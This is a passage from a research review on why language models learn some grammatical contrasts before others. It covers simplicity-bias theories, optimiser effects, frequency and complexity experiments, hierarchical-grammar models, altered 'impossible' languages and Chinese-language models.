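The papers behind these theories do not derive an order for BLiMP's contrasts. To do so, one would have to measure something different for each theory:

| Theory | What comes first | What to measure for each contrast |
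|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | strong patterns | how strongly the relevant words predict the correct form |
| Distributional simplicity bias | patterns that involve few words | the smallest group of words that settles the answer |
| Saddle-to-saddle | functions that need few units | the smallest network that can pass |
| Quanta | skills that reduce the loss most | how often the rule helps, and by how much |

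The quanta model is probably the easiest to apply. Suppose learning subject-verb agreement reduces the loss by half a bit on one word in 20, while learning a rule about quantifiers reduces it by a full bit on one word in 10,000. Agreement then reduces the average loss 250 times as much and should be learned much earlier. Island constraints may reduce the loss even less than the quantifier rule, because they mostly rule out sentences that hardly ever occur, and lowering a probability that is already tiny has little effect on the loss.

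Researchers can make all four measurements without knowing when a model learned the contrast, so these theories can define simplicity without referring to the order of learning. But an independent definition can still predict the wrong order. Qin and colleagues discuss earlier calculations in which the hierarchical rule for English questions was simpler than the linear one. This doesn't explain why models often learn the linear rule first, or why runs with the same data end up with different rules.

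Under the saddle-to-saddle theory, simplicity also depends on the architecture. A rule that needs one attention head might need many units in a recurrent network, so different architectures could learn the same contrasts in different orders. A shared order would suggest either that the same rules are simple for all of them or that the training text matters more than the number of units a rule needs.

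*Position* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that gradient descent may simply favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may happen to be more frequent in natural data. Comparing simple but rare contrasts with complex but common ones could separate the two explanations. BLiMP has some simple but rare contrasts. In "No guest ate at most two cakes", the conflict is between "no" and "at most", but few sentences provide evidence about it. A theory that orders contrasts by the number of words involved would predict that models learn this one fairly early, while the quanta model would predict that they learn it late.

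### Changing the optimiser and the schedule

The most direct test is to change how the network learns while keeping the data the same. For image classifiers, the choice among conventional training methods seems to matter little. Hacohen and colleagues found a shared learning order across different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) and learning rates. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained with several optimisers rely only on the simple feature when a simple feature and a complex one each give the answer.

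Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales each proposed update to a layer so that all the update's independent directions have about the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon in the deep linear network. In this version, all patterns grow at the same rate, and a pattern of strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s. The pattern of strength 1 therefore finishes in about half the time of the pattern of strength 4, whereas under ordinary gradient descent it takes much longer than the stronger pattern.

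The order now depends on the criterion for counting a pattern as learned. The network represents both patterns equally strongly until the weak one is fully learned, so both would pass a low fixed threshold at the same time. But the weak pattern reaches 90% of its own final strength first. With ordinary gradient descent, the strong pattern comes first by either criterion.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small image network. They trained it on handwritten digits with one bright pixel added, whose position also identified the digit. With ordinary gradient descent, the network relied only on the digit's shape for much longer than with Muon. At the end of training it still relied more on the shape, while the network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Both were trained on the same images, so the optimiser changed both how the network learned and what it relied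 on in the end.

SAM is another exception, like Muon. It is a variant of gradient descent designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Simplified transformers trained with SAM also learn different patterns more evenly, according to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026).

For language models, these studies provide evidence about learning phases. Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with a much longer warm-up of 14,300 steps, and the curves for unigram and bigram text did not consistently change shape. The n-gram phases therefore don't seem to be caused by Pythia's short warm-up, even though their timing follows the number of steps more closely than the number of tokens. Changing the training objective had a larger effect in BERT, where a penalty on syntactic attention prevented the usual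 jump in grammar scores.

None of these experiments compares the order in which models learn grammatical contrasts under different optimisers. The results for Muon come from simplified theory and toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale. Developers have already used Muon for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, but most research on grammar uses models older than Muon. If Muon also weakens the head start of strong patterns in language models, newer models trained with it may learn rare constructions earlier, relative to common ones, than Pythia or GPT-2 did.

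## Explanations from the structure and statistics of language

Gradient descent may favour common or simple patterns, but the training text determines which patterns are common and simple. The order of learning could therefore come mainly from the text. Models might learn a construction early because it is frequent, or because it relates only a few words or words that are close together. Controlled experiments show that frequency matters a great deal for individual words and less for general rules. In the most developed theory, which links the two explanations, a model can learn a dependency only once it has enough text to distinguish it from chance, and dependencies between distant words usually need more text.

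### Why frequency and complexity are hard to separate

Complex constructions are usually rarer because speakers build them by adding optional parts. Suppose one noun in ten has a relative clause, and each relative clause contains one noun, which has the same chance of having one. Then one noun in a hundred has a relative clause with another inside it. A model would learn plain nouns, then single clauses, then nested ones, whether it learns common constructions first or simple ones first.

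One way around this is to compare constructions with a similar structure but different frequencies. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does this for embedded questions ("I know what Ann bought") and pseudo-clefts ("What Ann bought was a car"). Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in a sample of English. Pythia models developed the internal mechanism for them sooner, though they eventually used a shared mechanism for both constructions. This supports the frequency explanation, but the two constructions also differ in meaning and in where the clause comes in the sentence, so experiments that change the frequencies directly are more convincing.

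It is also unclear which sentences to count as evidence for a rule. Sentences with agreement across a relative clause are rare, but every simple sentence with an agreeing verb provides some evidence for the rule.

### Verbs with controlled frequencies

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained nine BERT models from scratch, each on a version of Wikipedia in which 60 verbs occurred at a different frequency. To make each version, they removed every sentence with one of these verbs, then put back enough for each singular and plural form to occur a set number of times, from 1 to 10,000. The agreement rule and the test sentences were always the same, so complexity can't explain any difference between the models.

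Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. The models generally needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it was singular or plural. A probe showed that most errors on rare verbs came from misjudging the number of the verb or its subject, not from failing to apply the agreement rule. BERT also did fairly well on subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in its training text. Its error rate on these pairs in natural sentences was 8.8%, compared with 3.3% for pairs that had occurred together.

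In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the frequency of the other. The models made more errors on the first form as the other became more common. This time the probe's accuracy showed no such trend, so the models still had the information about number but predicted the more common form anyway. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT trained on ordinary Wikipedia text had an error rate of 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other, and 62.5% when it was at least 16 times rarer.

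These results come from finished models, but they suggest how frequency could affect timing. If a model needs 100 examples of a verb form, it will see enough of a form that occurs 10,000 times in a shuffled text within about the first 1% of the text, but it will need almost the whole text for a form that occurs only 100 times.

The results also seem to conflict with White and Arase's finding that rare test words hardly affect agreement. The amount of training text may explain the difference. A word that occurs once every 14 million words still occurs about 70,000 times in a trillion words, far more often than Wei and colleagues' models needed.

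Competition between forms also matters for whole constructions. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that changed how often ten verbs occurred in the patterns "gave the book to Ann" and "gave Ann the book". Tripling the frequency of the first pattern, the conventional one for these verbs, strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on the paper's scale, while tripling that of the second weakened the preference by only 0.29. The changes in frequency therefore caused the changes in preference, but the effects may differ in size during pre-training.

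### Rare constructions learn from common ones

In the quanta model, skills are independent, so a construction that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) tested LSTMs on words like "ever" and "any" in nine contexts that allow them, such as after "not", after "rarely" and in "if" clauses. In the training text, "not" and similar negations allowed such a word in 712 of every 100,000 sentences, and adverbs like "rarely" did so in 23.

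In rarer contexts, the LSTMs needed fewer examples to reach 95% of their final accuracy. The correlation between a context's frequency and the number of examples needed was 0.89. Weber and colleagues conclude that the models transfer what they learn from common contexts to rare ones.

This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the number of examples a model has received is the context's frequency multiplied by the training time. The correlation would have been perfect if the LSTMs had learned all nine contexts at the same moment, so it doesn't show whether they learned the rare contexts later. But it does count against a simple frequency account in which every context needs the same number of examples, because then there would be no correlation.

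Weber and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence of transfer. For each context, they trained LSTMs on a text that kept "ever", "any" and similar words in that context but replaced the sentences where these words appeared in other contexts. In seven of the nine contexts, LSTMs trained on the full text learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. The full text generally helped more with rarer contexts (r = 0.76). A model can therefore learn a rare construction earlier than expected from its frequency if related constructions are common.

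*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed all direct evidence for a rule from the training text, with no consistent effect on transformers or LSTMs. Scores on forming questions improved, and the paper suggests that because the removed sentences were complex, the remaining text may have been easier to learn from. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* looked for the sentences that contribute most to learning 15 grammatical phenomena. Even with the full text available, most of the 60,000 most influential sentences were indirect evidence.

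However, *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models learned how to use invented words added to the training text from direct evidence, such as a word's occurrence before "loves herself", but not from indirect evidence. One possibility is that the filtered texts in other studies still contained some direct evidence. Another is that an invented word poses the same problem as Wei and colleagues' rare verbs, because the model may have learned the rule but not what kind of word this is.

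How well models learn a fixed phrase also depends on how often that phrase appears. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models' performance on "let alone" and "much less" was related to the make-up of their training text. The paper contrasts this with a study by Bunzeck and colleagues, in which changing the mix of basic sentence types, such as questions and commands, had little effect on learning curves.

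### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated how much text a network should need to learn each layer of an artificial grammar. Their random hierarchy model generates a sentence in three steps:

1. Pick one of v symbols at random for the top of a tree.
2. Replace it with a string of s symbols from the layer below, choosing at random from the m strings that the symbol allows.
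3. Do the same for every new symbol until the bottom layer, whose symbols are the words.

With s = 2 and three layers, every sentence has eight words. No two symbols in a layer allow the same string, so each sentence can be analysed in only one way. The network must predict the eighth word from the other seven.

The seventh and eighth words come from the same symbol one layer up, so they are closely related. The fifth and sixth words are connected to the eighth only through a symbol two layers up, and the first four only through the top symbol. Each further layer between two words and the symbol they share adds random choices and makes their correlation m times weaker.

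A correlation measured in a sample also contains noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Detecting a correlation that is m times weaker therefore takes m² times as many examples. For relations that pass through layer ℓ, the number needed is

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, this gives:

| Layer | Words that help predict the eighth | Examples needed |
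|---|---|---|
| 1 | seventh | 341 |
| 2 | fifth to seventh | about 21,800 |
| 3 | all seven | about 1.4 million |

A network that can detect these correlations can discover the hidden symbols. If two word pairs have the same correlations with the last word, they probably come from the same symbol, much as "the cat" and "my dog" are both noun phrases. The network can then treat them as equivalent. A model that only counted whole sentences would need to see all 67 million possible ones.

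Transformers trained on such sentences improved in steps, at roughly the predicted amounts of data. Cagnetta and Wyart also looked inside convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole sentence. At about the predicted points, parts of these networks stopped distinguishing strings that came from the same hidden symbol.

Complexity and frequency are much easier to separate in the model than in natural text. In an eight-word sentence, bottom-layer rules are used four times as often as top-layer rules, but the top layer needs 4,096 times as many examples, which rule frequency alone can't explain.

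Cagnetta and Wyart have not proved that gradient descent must follow this path. Their thresholds also apply to networks trained on data sets of different sizes, rather than to successive steps of one run. The two cases should be similar when nearly all the text in a run is new to the model, as it usually is in large-scale pre-training.

Architecture still affects how much data a network needs. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that convolutional networks improved faster than transformers as training data increased on the same kind of artificial text, because their design matches the tree structure of the text.

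### Correlations in real text

Real sentences don't have trees of a fixed shape or equally likely rules, so one wouldn't expect the same clear steps. But the central argument requires only that correlations weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart tested it with networks that predicted Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles one character at a time. In Shakespeare, the correlation between characters t positions apart fell roughly as t^(−1.4). The length of context a network can use should then grow as P^(1/2.8), where P is the amount of training text, so doubling that length takes about seven times as much text. Networks given only a short context stopped improving sooner, at about the amount of text predicted to let them use all of that context.

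Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the test to models that predict tokens. They measured two properties of a text: how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance (an exponent β) and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer (an exponent γ). From these they predicted

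usable context ∝ P^(1/2β)

loss above its minimum ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

where P is now the number of training tokens.

| Text | β | γ | Extra text needed to double the context | Predicted loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written children's stories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 3.4 times as much | 0.185 |
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.265 | 3.7 times as much | 0.141 |

The loss of transformers trained on these texts fell at close to the predicted rates, although no part of the formula was fitted to their learning curves. This is strong evidence that the statistics of a text control how quickly models learn to use longer contexts, which could explain the n-gram phases. It is less direct evidence about grammar, because the correlations include all links between tokens, such as a shared topic. The test also covers contexts of only a few tens of tokens, though that is enough for most grammatical contrasts.

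It is less certain that real text resembles a simple tree. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, built a tree-shaped version of an n-gram model and trained it on children's stories. The model predicted words about as well as possible with up to eight tokens of context, but less well than deep transformers with longer contexts. Better training methods might close part of that gap.

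The theory can also explain why Evanson and colleagues' models matched verbs to the nearest noun. That noun is usually the subject, so the correlation is strong and a model can detect it early. To learn the exceptions, the model must detect weaker correlations between more distant words. Distance matters only because it usually weakens the correlation, so a model could still learn a strong correlation between distant words before a weak one between neighbours. That may be why models trained on some small artificial languages learned the most global dependency first.

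### Altered languages

If the order comes from the text, changing the language should change how models learn. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on English and on "impossible" languages, made by altering English in ways that no human language is thought to allow. Some shuffle the words of each sentence and others reverse them. In another, the marker for a singular or plural verb comes four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

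Perplexity was lowest for English or its closest equivalent throughout training, and clear differences appeared after about 500 steps. Completely random shuffling was the hardest to learn. Shuffling words only within groups of three did much less harm than shuffling them within groups of ten, and reversing sentences made little difference. These results would be expected if the distance between related words matters most, because reversing a sentence preserves those distances.

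GPT-2 learned the four-word rule, but less well than the normal one. It used the same internal mechanism for both, carrying information about the subject to the position just before the marker. In the version closest to English, this mechanism was almost perfect by about step 1,500, earlier than in the others.

Researchers disagree about what these results show. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers objects that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 had lower perplexity on some impossible languages than on some real ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) concludes that GPT-2 does not separate real languages from impossible ones, because the learning curves for altered versions of a language are close to the curve for the original. According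 to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), larger models are less sensitive to such changes in structure.

Two of Kallini's co-authors reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the useful question is which changes make a language harder to learn, not whether models can learn impossible languages at all. That question is also more useful here, because the differences between shuffles are informative even if GPT-2 doesn't separate every real language from every impossible one.

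Subtler changes also slow learning. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of English or Japanese word order at a time, creating combinations that are rare among the world's languages. For example, they put English prepositions after their nouns but left verbs before their objects. Models often learned these versions more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. Mistakes in the altered text may explain part of the delay. For one of the five changes to English, involving words like "is", only 59% of the swaps were correct.

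These studies compare how fast and how well models learn, not whether they go through the same phases. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the n-gram phases in an altered language or ranked its grammatical contrasts by when models learn them. Shuffled languages would be a good place to start. Shuffling leaves word frequencies unchanged, so models should still go through the early frequency phase, but random shuffling should remove most of what they could gain from longer word sequences.

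### Languages other than English

Almost all the evidence on the order of learning comes from models trained on English. The most detailed exception is *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which trained Pythia-style models on up to three billion tokens of Chinese books and tested them on 118 paradigms. It found U-shaped learning curves for several phenomena.

The final scores suggest both similarities and differences between English and Chinese. Quantifiers are difficult in both languages, and the largest Chinese model was at chance on them (49.9%). It also scored only 56.4% on reflexives, which GPT-2 does well on in English. But the reflexive tests are not equivalent, because the Chinese sentences can include a distracting pronoun, as in "Her little brother hates himself", and people found this category the hardest.

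An earlier language can also affect how a model learns English. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) trained models on German, Persian, Swedish or Basque before English, with all the text written as speech sounds. On a test of English grammar, the models' learning curves separated after English training began and stayed apart until near the end of training. The models all received the same kind of English, so the statistics of English alone can't explain the difference.

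No published study appears to have ranked comparable contrasts by acquisition time in models of two languages. Chinese lacks subject-verb agreement, the most-studied contrast in English. But Liu, Shen and colleagues took some of their paradigms from BLiMP, and their Chinese models have the same basic design as the English Pythia models, so researchers could rank the shared paradigms in both. The most informative paradigms would be equally complex in both languages but much more common in one, because the frequency and complexity accounts would then predict different orders.
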